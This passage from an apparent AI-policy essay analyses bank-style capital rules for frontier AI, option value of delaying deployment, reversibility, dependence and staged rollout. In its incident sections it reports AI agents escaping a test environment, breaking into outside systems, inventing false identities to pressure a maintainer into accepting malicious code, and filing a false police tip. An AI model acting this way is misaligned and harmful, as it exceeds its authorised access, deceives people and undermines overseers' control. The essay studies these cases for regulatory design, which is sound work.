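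The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. A model that refuses a direct request for a poison recipe but supplies one halfway through a long chemistry project would get a low score.

Mehta works through an invented example. Model X is an AI agent that about 400 researchers use inside a large AI company. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is about 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85, because it has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot release code by itself. Its reach is about 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because only employees use it but the code it writes feeds into other systems. The central estimate is:

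ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The company has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the regulator uses the top of each range instead:

ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it only because of the uncertainty. Models in this tier need at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing. Three groups have tested Model X.

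| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X is 412 weighted hours short. It also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. The company must therefore restrict the model's network connections, stop it from writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. The company must also arrange an independent evaluation before the regulator reconsiders the model's tier.

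The formula gives the company a good reason to bring in outside testers and give them more access. Its own team would need about 1,370 more hours to make up the shortfall. The national institute would need 1,030 with its present access, but only 412 if the company let it inspect the model's internal workings. This incentive doesn't depend on predicting what the testers will find.

### Tighter requirements during a surge

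Mehta maps six bank rules onto AI, and notes which of them already have partial equivalents.

| Bank rule | Mehta's AI version | Existing equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing and audits for riskier systems | None in full |
| Stricter rules for the most important banks | Stricter rules for systemically important AI companies | The EU's category of models with systemic risk |
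| Counter-cyclical buffers | Requirements that tighten when capabilities surge | None |
| Public disclosure | Published compute use, test results and incidents | Partial EU rules and voluntary reports |
| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Pause commitments in early company policies |
| Technical experts at the central bank | Machine-learning experts in government | Institutes in the UK, US and EU |

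A company would count as systemically important if its failure or a security breach could seriously harm the wider AI ecosystem. Its requirements would then depend on its whole operation as well as on each model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has also argued for regulating the companies that build the most powerful models, partly because criteria for individual models, such as training compute, go out of date quickly.

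The counter-cyclical rule has no precedent in AI. Mehta would require more testing and tighter controls when AI capabilities are advancing unusually fast, just as some countries make banks hold more capital in a boom. A Capability Surge Index would track how quickly the combined ECAR of the systemically important companies is changing, whether models have crossed danger thresholds announced in advance, and how fast scores on standard tests of AI agents are rising. It would look back over anywhere from a few weeks to a few quarters. The regulator would have to respond to the index publicly but could choose how.

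Mehta expects this rule to discourage racing, and thinks companies would find a moving threshold harder to game than a fixed one. Mehta also argues that a rule that visibly relaxes in quiet periods is more likely to survive a change of government. However, a bank can use its buffer to absorb losses in a slump, while an AI company cannot use a thousand hours of past testing that way, so relaxing the AI rule only makes it cheaper to follow.

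Another weakness of the index is that its main inputs, autonomy and reach, are measured relative to the industry's maximum, so they do not reflect progress that the whole industry makes together. Suppose a regulator measures autonomy by how long an agent can work without help. The best agent manages 10 hours and Model X manages 7, so Model X scores 0.7. A year later the best agent manages 100 hours and Model X's successor manages 70, which is still 0.7. The original Model X now scores 0.07 and its ECAR has fallen by 90 percent, although it is no safer than before. The index's other two inputs would reflect some of the progress, and Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry. A fixed scale would avoid the problem, but someone would have to decide in advance how high it should go.

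### How hard a surge is to measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure a surge in AI progress at Anthropic. Its staff worked inside the company from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on the main index of capability, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. A regulator whose rules tightened at 1.5 could have justified either tightening them or leaving them unchanged, depending on which estimate it used.

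The public also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers move faster.

Anthropic's current policy has a trigger similar to Mehta's. The company must take extra precautions if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before, and if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the change. In August Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's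 private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In an earlier filing it had admitted that it noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. At the end of the month it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The policy did not list a release pause among the precautions for this threshold.

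Relying on expectations was reasonable, because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But Zinner points out that the company has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge the decision. A trigger based on past data may come too late, and one based on expectations depends on a forecast. Mehta would combine the two: past trends would set the basic requirement, and a failed danger test could tighten it immediately. This would speed up the response only to dangers that have a test.

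### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A completely sealed-off model has a reach close to zero, and therefore an ECAR close to zero, however capable it is. Mehta would therefore set a small minimum reach for any highly capable model and recalculate the score whenever a model gained new connections. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 show why a minimum is necessary, since they would have counted as isolated until they escaped. With a minimum reach of 0.05 and autonomy of 0.85, a sealed-off version of Model X would have an ECAR of about 1.3 × 10²⁵, only a quarter of the strictest tier's threshold. Whether that is high enough depends on how likely such a model is to escape.

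Companies could also improve their scores without making their systems safer. Banks did this by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models, so the latest Basel rules prevent a bank that uses its own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and would make companies publish the standard score next to their own. Independent auditors could check both.

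Giannetti (2026), in a paper for a European Central Bank forum, finds that complexity in banking rules seems to make strict regulation harder to get around, and is harmful only when the rules are lax. This somewhat favours Mehta's use of several measurements, provided the required scores are demanding.

Hours may already be a poor measure of testing. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it has built an automated system for attacking its own safeguards against biological weapons. Its goal was to match or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, and it considers that goal met. If a regulator counted every hour that each copy of such a system ran, a company could meet the 1,000-hour requirement overnight. Counting none of those hours would ignore what may be the best testing available.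 Mehta would give less credit for repeated attacks on the same weaknesses, but then someone would have to judge the quality of the testing, which counting hours was supposed to avoid.

Mehta's regulator would also look for risks that several companies share. It would track which companies use the same base models, training data and cloud providers, and would raise an alert if one method of bypassing safeguards worked at two or more companies. This addresses the gap that Kress and Zhang found in bank rules, but the necessary measurements do not exist yet. Mehta acknowledges that banks needed decades of regular reporting before anyone could measure their connections, but replies that the proposed reporting system would start to produce such data for AI. This is a good argument for the voluntary trial that Mehta proposes first, but a weaker one for binding limits that rely on data nobody has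 collected.

Some differences would remain even with good data. Auditors can check a bank's capital because its accounts have to balance, but measurements of AI capability have no equivalent check. Investors and lenders constantly reassess a bank's risk, and Mehta sees no similar market check on AI companies. If a bank's buffer proves too small, the central bank can lend it cash as the lender of last resort. Nobody can do anything comparable once a misaligned AI system has spread. Mehta concludes that precautions taken in advance matter more for AI than for banks. It also follows that setting the buffer too low would do much more harm with AI than with banks.

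The most general objection, which Mehta raises, is that the scores are estimates built on other estimates, so they may look rigorous and give officials false assurance. The reply is that the scheme copies what bank rules do rather than their exact form, and that people should test and correct the scores rather than treat them as finished measurements.

The paper contains no experiment, and every threshold in the worked example is illustrative. Mehta proposes exercises in which one team stages an emergency, such as an insider stealing a company's internal agent, and another team responds. These exercises could show whether reports reach the right people quickly, but they would show much less about whether 1,000 hours of testing is enough, because nobody would see how many real disasters the testing had prevented.

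### Supervisors and an industry regulator

Bank regulators supervise banks directly as well as setting ratios. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banking groups, and bank supervisors can demand documents, attend meetings and question staff. Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), argues for similar supervision of AI companies. A supervisor might notice that managers were overruling the safety team, which none of Mehta's scores would show. This matters when the list of known dangers is incomplete. But supervisors who spend years with one company may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, as a voluntary step toward such supervision.

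Another proposal would have the industry regulate itself under government oversight. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) takes this idea from financial regulation. Thomas's summary of the proposal, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, suggests that AI companies fund the regulator and share its board with independent directors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for a body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

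Such a regulator could require the same testing of every leading developer. A careful company would then no longer lose customers to a rival that tested less, which would address Anthropic's reason for giving up its unilateral commitments. But the companies would help set their own requirements and would have a reason to keep them low. The Cato Institute argues from the history of stock-market regulation that a clear division of work between private experts and government may not last. Mehta also worries that officials could use safety reports to spy on AI companies or punish those they dislike. Mehta would limit what companies have to report and make the law expire unless legislators renewed it.

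### Whether anyone can size a buffer without a forecast

Headroom depends on a forecast more openly than the other two kinds of buffer do, because someone has to predict where a dangerous ability begins and how quickly models are approaching it. Anthropic found that it could not do this confidently, even for a margin it had chosen itself.

Mehta's formulas include no explicit probability of disaster, but their weights still depend on a forecast. An hour of testing by the company's own team counts as 0.3 hours because Mehta assumes its testers are much less reliable than independent ones. If the weight were 0.7, Model X would have 1,068 weighted hours and would meet the requirement without further testing. Multiplying autonomy by reach also assumes that halving one reduces the danger as much as halving the other. AI developers have no record of catastrophes to check their weights against.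 Banks can check theirs against decades of defaults, and Aikman and colleagues still found that complex rules did badly when the data covered only a few years.

This favours a cruder rule, such as requiring independent experts with full access to test every model above a certain size for 500 hours. The regulator would have to guess fewer numbers, but it would treat a simple chatbot and a highly autonomous agent alike if they were the same size.

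Parts of Mehta's scheme need much less forecasting. People with very different expectations could agree that a more autonomous system with wider reach should have more testing. They could also agree to assume the worst about whatever a company refuses to disclose, a rule that penalizes secrecy no matter which danger turns out to be real. Model X's developer could leave the strictest tier by proving that the central estimates of autonomy and reach were right. Proving only the autonomy figure would not be enough, because ECAR would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵.

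A forecast is hardest to avoid when a regulator decides how large the buffer should be. The regulator could instead base the size on how much society is willing to pay for precautions, as a gambler decides to take only £50 in cash to the casino. A third of the research budget is a defensible amount. But the gambler can lose no more than the £50, whereas a company that spends a third of its budget on safety has limited only its spending on precautions, not the possible loss.

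## Reversibility and the value of waiting to learn

A company that cannot work out how large a buffer it needs can still try to avoid mistakes it cannot undo. Suppose two hospitals adopt the same AI system for reading scans. One keeps enough radiologists to go back to reading scans without it within a week, while the other dismisses them all. If the system turns out to miss a rare tumour, the first hospital can stop using it almost at once, even if nobody there predicted the fault, while the second may have to go on using it for a year.

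But it pays its radiologists every month, and the fault may never appear. To decide whether to keep them, it needs some idea of what the ability to change course is worth.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices, such as clearing a forest for farmland. If a planner clears the forest this year and biologists find next year that it held something valuable, the planner cannot restore it, whereas waiting would have kept both options open. Economists call the gain from choosing after learning quasi-option value. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, most studies compare clearing the forest now with preserving it forever and leave out the option of waiting to learn more.

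The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that has finished a system and could not withdraw it after deployment. Deploying earns 10 now. Later it earns another 100 if the system proves safe, and loses 200 if it does not. If the developer waits, it earns nothing now, but it finds out whether the system is safe and deploys only if it is. With p as the probability that the system is safe:

deploy now = 10 + 100p − 200(1 − p) = 300p − 190

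wait and learn = 100p

At p = 0.7, deploying now has an expected value of 20 and waiting has an expected value of 70. A developer who waits gives up the early 10 but avoids a 30 percent chance of losing 200.

Waiting is better for every p below 0.95, so someone who thinks the system is probably dangerous and someone who is 90 percent sure it is safe should both wait. At p = 0.97, deploying now is better, worth 101 compared with 97 for waiting. The developer is maximizing its average result and need not dislike risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the original model does not assume risk aversion either.

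If it learns nothing while it waits, however, it faces the same gamble later without the early 10. At p = 0.7, waiting is then worth 10, compared with 20 for deploying now. A modest chance of learning reverses this. If the wait settles the question with probability q and otherwise reveals nothing, waiting is worth 10 + 60q, which exceeds 20 when q is above one in six.

Economists measure the benefit of waiting in two ways. One is quasi-option value, which Fisher describes as the value of information to someone who has not yet committed. Here it is 70 − 10 = 60. The other is the gain over the best choice the developer could commit to today, which is 70 − 20 = 50. Fisher treated the two as equivalent, but Traeger (2014) distinguishes them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The developer should use the second measure, 50, when it decides whether to wait.

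Real estimates of these values are scarce and vary widely. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75 percent of what they would pay for the cleanup. An AI developer would have to guess most of the numbers in the calculation above.

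### When delay does its own damage

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. In the standard example, a government that delays cutting emissions may avoid spending money it cannot recover, but the warming that happens in the meantime is also hard to reverse. Similarly, patients may die while a developer spends another year testing a medical AI system that might have saved them. We can subtract such losses from the value of waiting. At p = 0.7, the developer should still wait if the permanent loss from delay is below 50, but in a pandemic the loss could easily be larger.

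Some harms also become visible only when people use the system. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) finds that if regulators learn about harms from use, society should generally adopt AI faster to reveal them sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short account of Gans's work, gives the replacement of workers as an example of a harm that is hard to assess beforehand. The argument for faster adoption is much stronger if people can withdraw the AI afterwards.

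Suppose the developer could withdraw its system at the first sign of trouble, and so lose 20 instead of 200. At p = 0.7, deploying now would be worth 10 + 70 − 6 = 74, slightly more than waiting, and it would remain the better choice as long as the loss stayed below about 33. A company that wants to move quickly therefore has a good reason to spend money on being able to withdraw its system.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns about the risks over time, but find that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. For a single firm, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) recommends, in some conditions, a small pilot as a middle course between waiting and full deployment. The pilot costs less than full deployment and teaches the firm things about its own organisation that it would not learn by waiting. The paper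 also cites a warning that a chance to decide later is a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, a limited loss if things go badly and a genuine decision still to make. A pilot in which an AI agent could send irrevocable payments of any size would not limit the loss.

Safety knowledge gained during a pause can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares doing safety research before further AI development with doing it later. Early research protects more of the development, but it may apply less well to later models. If each step up in capability halves the usefulness of existing safety knowledge, only an eighth of that usefulness remains after three steps. Later research may also be more productive because stronger models can help. But a developer that postpones the research faces the earlier risks without its protection, and one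 that pauses may still face risks from its existing models while it learns. In the paper's simplest scenario, where research is equally productive at all times and never goes out of date, learning first is best.

### Expecting to learn does not always favour flexibility

It seems to follow that the more people expect to learn, the more flexible they should stay. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved this for an all-or-nothing choice that fixes everything afterwards. Better information can raise only the value of waiting, because someone who has already committed can no longer use it. Likewise, in Epstein's model of a planner who paves over farmland for highways a piece at a time, the more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave at the start.

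The rule fails in Epstein's model of saving. A person divides some wealth among three periods and cannot get back money already spent. Before the second period, the person learns something about what investments will earn. The prospect of better information is a reason to save more, because the person will be able to invest more wisely, but also a reason to spend more now, because a well-informed investor can worry less about the future. The outcome depends on the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly someone dislikes gambling with a given share of their wealth. The person saves more if it is below 1, saves less and so keeps fewer options open if it is above 1, and saves the same amount if it is exactly 1.

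An AI company could face a similar choice about how much of its safety budget to spend this year. If it expects much better tests next year, it might save money for them. It might also reasonably save less, because each of those tests will achieve more.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, find that the usual rule depends heavily on how economists describe irreversibility. The standard models treat reversal as impossible, or infinitely costly. If the planner can reverse a decision at a cost that rises smoothly with the size of the change, the prospect of better information may favour a larger or a smaller first step. Most AI deployments are of this kind, since a company can withdraw a system at a cost. For these deployments, expecting to know more next year is not enough to show that a smaller deployment is better. The argument is much more reliable for a step that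 nobody can reverse at any price.

### Free information and other people's reactions

The case for waiting also assumes that learning does no harm. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved this for a single consistent decision maker who gets the information free. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) sets out the theorem and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

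Good's theorem compares two plans. In one, a person makes a free observation and then picks the option with the highest expected utility. In the other, the person picks an option straight away. The first plan has at least as high an expected utility as the second, and a higher one unless some single option would be best whatever the observation showed. If f(j, k) is the probability of result k times the expected utility of option j given that result, then:

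Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

On the left side, the person can choose a different option for each result, while on the right they must choose one option for all results. For the developer who has already waited, the left side is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, and the right side is 10, the value of deploying without knowing whether the system is safe. The left side cannot be smaller than the right, because the person could always ignore the result and choose as before.

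New information can do harm when other people act on it. Suppose two AI companies know that one of them has a serious flaw in its system, but not which. Both would gain by agreeing to share the cost. If a free public test identifies the flawed system before they sign, the other company will refuse, and both will have lost the protection they wanted. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) shows that information in such settings can help everyone, help only the person who receives it, help only somebody else, or harm both sides. *The Positive Value of Information* (Neyman, 1991) defends a narrower version of the principle that more information cannot hurt. If only one player's information improves, and we compare the outcomes within one larger game, that player cannot end up worse off. This suggests that the harm comes from how others respond to a player being better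 informed, not from the knowledge itself.

In AI development, information could speed up a race. *Racing to the precipice* models several teams that can skimp on safety to finish first, and finds that the danger increases as they learn more about each other's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that the effect depends on what they learn. Companies that discover they are close together may cut corners, but those that discover they are far apart may compete less. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, it makes everyone better off. A pause for testing could therefore backfire if the published results show two companies that they are nearly tied in a race where a small lead decides the winner.

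A rival may also deploy while a careful developer waits. Suppose the developer could keep the rival out by deploying first. If the rival deploys first, it takes all the gains, but the developer would still lose 200 in a disaster. At p = 0.7, if the rival deploys first with probability s, waiting is worth 70 − 130s to the developer. The developer should wait only if s is below about 38 percent.

Society's calculation is different because it gains from a safe system whoever sells it. If the rival's system is equally likely to be safe, the worst result of waiting is that the rival deploys now, which is worth the same 20 to society. Society therefore loses nothing by waiting and may gain 50. If the rival is careless and its system has only a 50 percent chance of being safe, its deployment is worth −40. Society should then prefer the careful developer to wait only if s is below about 45 percent.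 The objection is strongest when the rival is both quick and careless. In other cases it mostly shows that a developer acting in its own interest may deploy too early, which is a reason for rules that bind all the leading developers.

Good's theorem also assumes that whoever decides later will choose well. If they can't be trusted to do so, closing an option permanently can be safer than keeping it open. Suppose p is only 0.2, and a company stores its system until it knows more. Its next managers might deploy the system even after learning that it is unsafe. If the chance of that is r, waiting is worth 20 − 160r, while destroying the system is worth 0, so the company should destroy it if r is above one in eight.

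### What a developer can take back

AI companies release models in two main ways. They either publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can run a copy, or host the model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet. The table shows how three ways of reversing a release apply to each.

| | What people can undo | Who can undo it | Main cost | How long it stays possible |
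|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Almost nothing, beyond stopping new downloads from the official site | Nobody can recall every copy | No payment is enough | Until someone else has a copy |
| Hosted access | Future use of the model | The developer | Lost revenue and disruption for customers | While no copy has leaked and customers can manage without it |
| Rollback to an earlier model | A bad update | The developer, or customers if the old model is still on offer | Lost improvements, and keeping the old model ready | Until the developer retires the old model or other software stops working with it |
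| Shutdown or retirement plan | Reliance on one model | The developer's managers, or a regulator with legal powers | Drills and moving customers elsewhere | While people keep the plan up to date |
| Human fallback | Reliance on AI for essential work | The organisation that uses the AI | Wages and training for staff it seldom needs | While the staff still have the skills and equipment |

Publishing a model's weights is the closest equivalent to clearing the forest, because it can't be undone. If researchers later find that the model can help someone make a weapon, the developer can issue a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. Honest users also benefit from this permanence, because no company can take the model away from them. In mid-2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best Western models.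 An American developer that keeps its weights private can therefore control its own model, but not similar abilities elsewhere.

A developer can withdraw hosted access within minutes, but this stops only future use. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during a test with internet access. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. If the code had been accepted and spread to other people's computers, switching off the model would not have removed it. A thief who copied a hosted model could also keep using it, or publish it, after the developer withdrew access.

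Withdrawal works best together with a cap. In the earlier example, an online shop's AI agent can refund at most £2,000 a day. If the staff need up to three days to notice a fault and one more to switch off the agent, the shop can lose at most £8,000 in refunds. Without the cap, the same delay could ruin the shop. Rolling back the agent also can't make customers' addresses private again if it has leaked them.

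Rollback disrupts customers less than full withdrawal because they still have a working model, but it helps only if the older model doesn't share the fault. It also needs preparation. If a bank has spent a year adapting its software to a new model, that software may no longer work with the old one, even if the developer has kept the old model.

Shutdown and retirement plans, which Mehta compares to the plans banks make for their own failure, settle in advance how a model will be taken out of service. A useful plan specifies who can order a shutdown, which customers need help first, and what happens to tasks the AI agents have half finished. It also specifies whether the model's weights will be deleted or stored. Deleting them prevents later theft or misuse, but it is irreversible, and afterward researchers can no longer study the model and customers can no longer return to it. Storing them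 under tight security keeps those options open, but the weights could still be stolen or misused.

### How dependence disables the off switch

A shutdown plan can also fail because shutting the system down has become too harmful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's 2026 Jackson Hole conference, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) calls the "kill switch" for AI trading partly an illusion. Automated traders already supply most of the buying and selling on which other investors rely. An abrupt shutdown would leave firms with half-completed hedges (trades meant to offset other risks) and trigger demands for cash, and human traders could not replace the lost trading. Brunnermeier describes these as speculative worst cases and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers.

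An AI system can become more expensive to switch off even if the off switch still works. Suppose a payments company finds a fault in its AI system that will lose it £5 million a month until engineers fix it. In the first year, the clerks who used to do the work could take over for a month at a cost of £2 million, so the managers switch the system off. If the same fault appears five years later, when the clerks have left, a month without the system would cost £50 million in lost business, so the managers leave the faulty system running.

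Brunnermeier compares this to satellite navigation, which has made paper maps harder to buy and people worse at finding their way without a screen. Cash is a closer parallel. As people switch to cards, the machines, depots and vans that distribute cash disappear, and nobody can rebuild them quickly during a cyberattack. When a blackout hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, people could pay only in cash. Several central banks pay to keep an emergency cash system for this reason.

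Dependence on AI reinforces itself in two ways. As people delegate more work to AI, developers learn from that use and improve the systems, so people delegate still more. And when many AI systems interact, the results become too complicated for people to follow, so people also hand over more of the supervision to AI.

People can lose control in this way without any AI system seizing it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By this definition, a government that can switch off every AI system in the country, but cannot then distribute food or pay pensions, has lost much of its control. Most discussions cover only whether people can restrain the AI, and by that standard this government is fully in charge.

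For financial markets, Brunnermeier proposes a separate venue for slower, simpler trades that excludes AI traders. If regulators had to shut down AI trading, essential business could move there. The human venue would operate every day, so traders would keep their skills, which is a large advantage over a written contingency plan. The drawback is that splitting buyers and sellers between two venues would make the market less efficient in normal times.

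Requiring a person to approve each of an AI's important actions costs less than keeping staff ready to take over its work, but it leaves an organization much less able to stop using the AI. Staff will approve actions without checking them if they get too many requests. They will also do so if they cannot understand what the AI is doing, even when they have time to check. Approving actions this way does not prepare them to do the work themselves.

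A hospital or bank could keep its own fallback by giving people a share of the ordinary work. If a bank handles 10,000 loan applications a day and 50 trained officers can each handle 40, the officers could deal with the most urgent fifth during an AI shutdown. But the bank must pay 50 salaries, and a competitor without a fallback can charge less. If the bank's collapse would hurt many other people, regulators have a good argument for requiring all banks to keep a fallback.

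Competition between AI developers also preserves some reversibility. Brunnermeier wants regulation early, before a few companies become indispensable, to keep it easy to switch to a rival's model or an older one. This would protect customers against one developer's bankruptcy or price rises, but less well against a flaw that all the leading models share.

Central banks could measure how reversible banks' use of AI still is. Brunnermeier suggests a stress test in which a widely used AI model fails, falls under an attacker's control or suddenly becomes unavailable, and banks must show that they could switch to another model and keep critical services running. A bank could also turn the model off for a day each year to see whether its staff can still do the work and what the day costs. If that cost rises every year, the bank is losing its ability to go back to working without the model, even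 if the off switch still works.

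## Slack in deployment

Slack is the spare time and capacity to notice and repair errors of any kind. A developer creates it by slowing the spread of an AI system or by keeping staff free to deal with problems. Even an organisation that can switch off a system within an hour cannot undo what the system did before anyone noticed a fault. The damage depends on how long the fault lasts and how many people use the system during that time.

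### How far a fault spreads before somebody fixes it

Suppose a system's reach, meaning the number of people or other systems it affects, doubles every d days, and the developer takes T days to find and fix a fault. In that time:

growth in reach = 2^(T/d)

If a system has 1,000 users when a fault appears, and the fault lasts 60 days, the system will have 4,000 users by the time it is fixed if reach doubles every 30 days, and 2,000 if reach doubles every 60 days. With the faster rollout, the developer could also hold the number to 2,000 by fixing the fault in 30 days. Only the ratio of the fault's duration T to the doubling time d matters, so doubling d has the same effect as halving T. The formula is the same for any fault, whether a wrong drug dose or a leaked password.

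The two are fully interchangeable only if the fault harms each user once, for example by leaking an address when someone signs up. Many faults do damage every day, and for those it makes more sense to add up the days that all users spend with the faulty system.

| Days to fix | Days for reach to double | Users when the fault is fixed | Total user-days with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 4,000 | 130,000 |
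| 60 | 60 | 2,000 | 87,000 |
| 30 | 30 | 2,000 | 43,000 |

By this measure, halving the repair time is twice as good as halving the rollout speed, because it also helps the first 1,000 users.

### Releasing a system in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a small group first and to larger groups later. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A regulator could impose a more general speed limit, such as barring any system from doubling its users in less than 60 days. Unlike a ceiling on compute or access, a speed limit doesn't restrict what the system can eventually do.

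Small groups of users reveal only common faults. If a fault harms one user in 10,000 each month, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of producing a case in its first month, while 100,000 users would produce about ten cases. A slower rollout can therefore lengthen T. If engineers investigate only after ten complaints, the fault will harm about ten people before the investigation begins, however fast the rollout. The slower rollout helps afterwards, because fewer people are using the system while engineers repair it.

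The first users may also differ from later ones. Security professionals testing a model are unlikely to find out how it affects a lonely teenager.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, nine days after that. The police called the delay unacceptable. The site had marked the tip as spam, for reasons officials did not explain, so no detective received it.

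If a fault lasted 81 days in a system whose reach doubled every 30 days, reach would grow 6.5-fold. Nearly all of T was the time it took to notice the fault, so requiring developers to report such incidents within a day of noticing them would lower the figure only to 5.4. If Anthropic had found the tip in ten days and still taken nine to report it, the figure would be about 1.6.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. A search for faults can have gaps, as this list of forbidden actions did. Anthropic began a large review of its old cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic reported three cases in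 which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records, but nobody had looked for it.

That review covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff came across the missing transcripts in August and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and reported on 9 September that it had found nothing else as serious. The false tip was discovered 19 days later. It may have taken longer to find partly because it was much less serious than a break-in.

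A developer can slow a rollout without any idea of what might go wrong. To shorten T, someone has to recognise the fault, which is harder if nobody has imagined that kind of fault. Slower rollout therefore depends less on a forecast than faster detection does. But a developer still needs an estimate of T to decide how slow the rollout should be. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and few companies would accept a rollout slow enough to keep reach from more than doubling in that time.

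### Preparing before a capability spreads

Slack can also protect people who don't use the system. Once a developer has built a model that can help someone attack a power grid, other developers will eventually build one too, and more cheaply. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time before such an ability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. A government that tried to block access permanently would have to watch more and more people as the necessary equipment got cheaper. Toner would use the buffer to prepare, for example by helping power and water companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

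Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, propose the same kind of preparation. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability at a given level of spread. They recommend it alongside attempts to limit the spread. Such attempts get harder as the number of developers grows, and they also block good uses.

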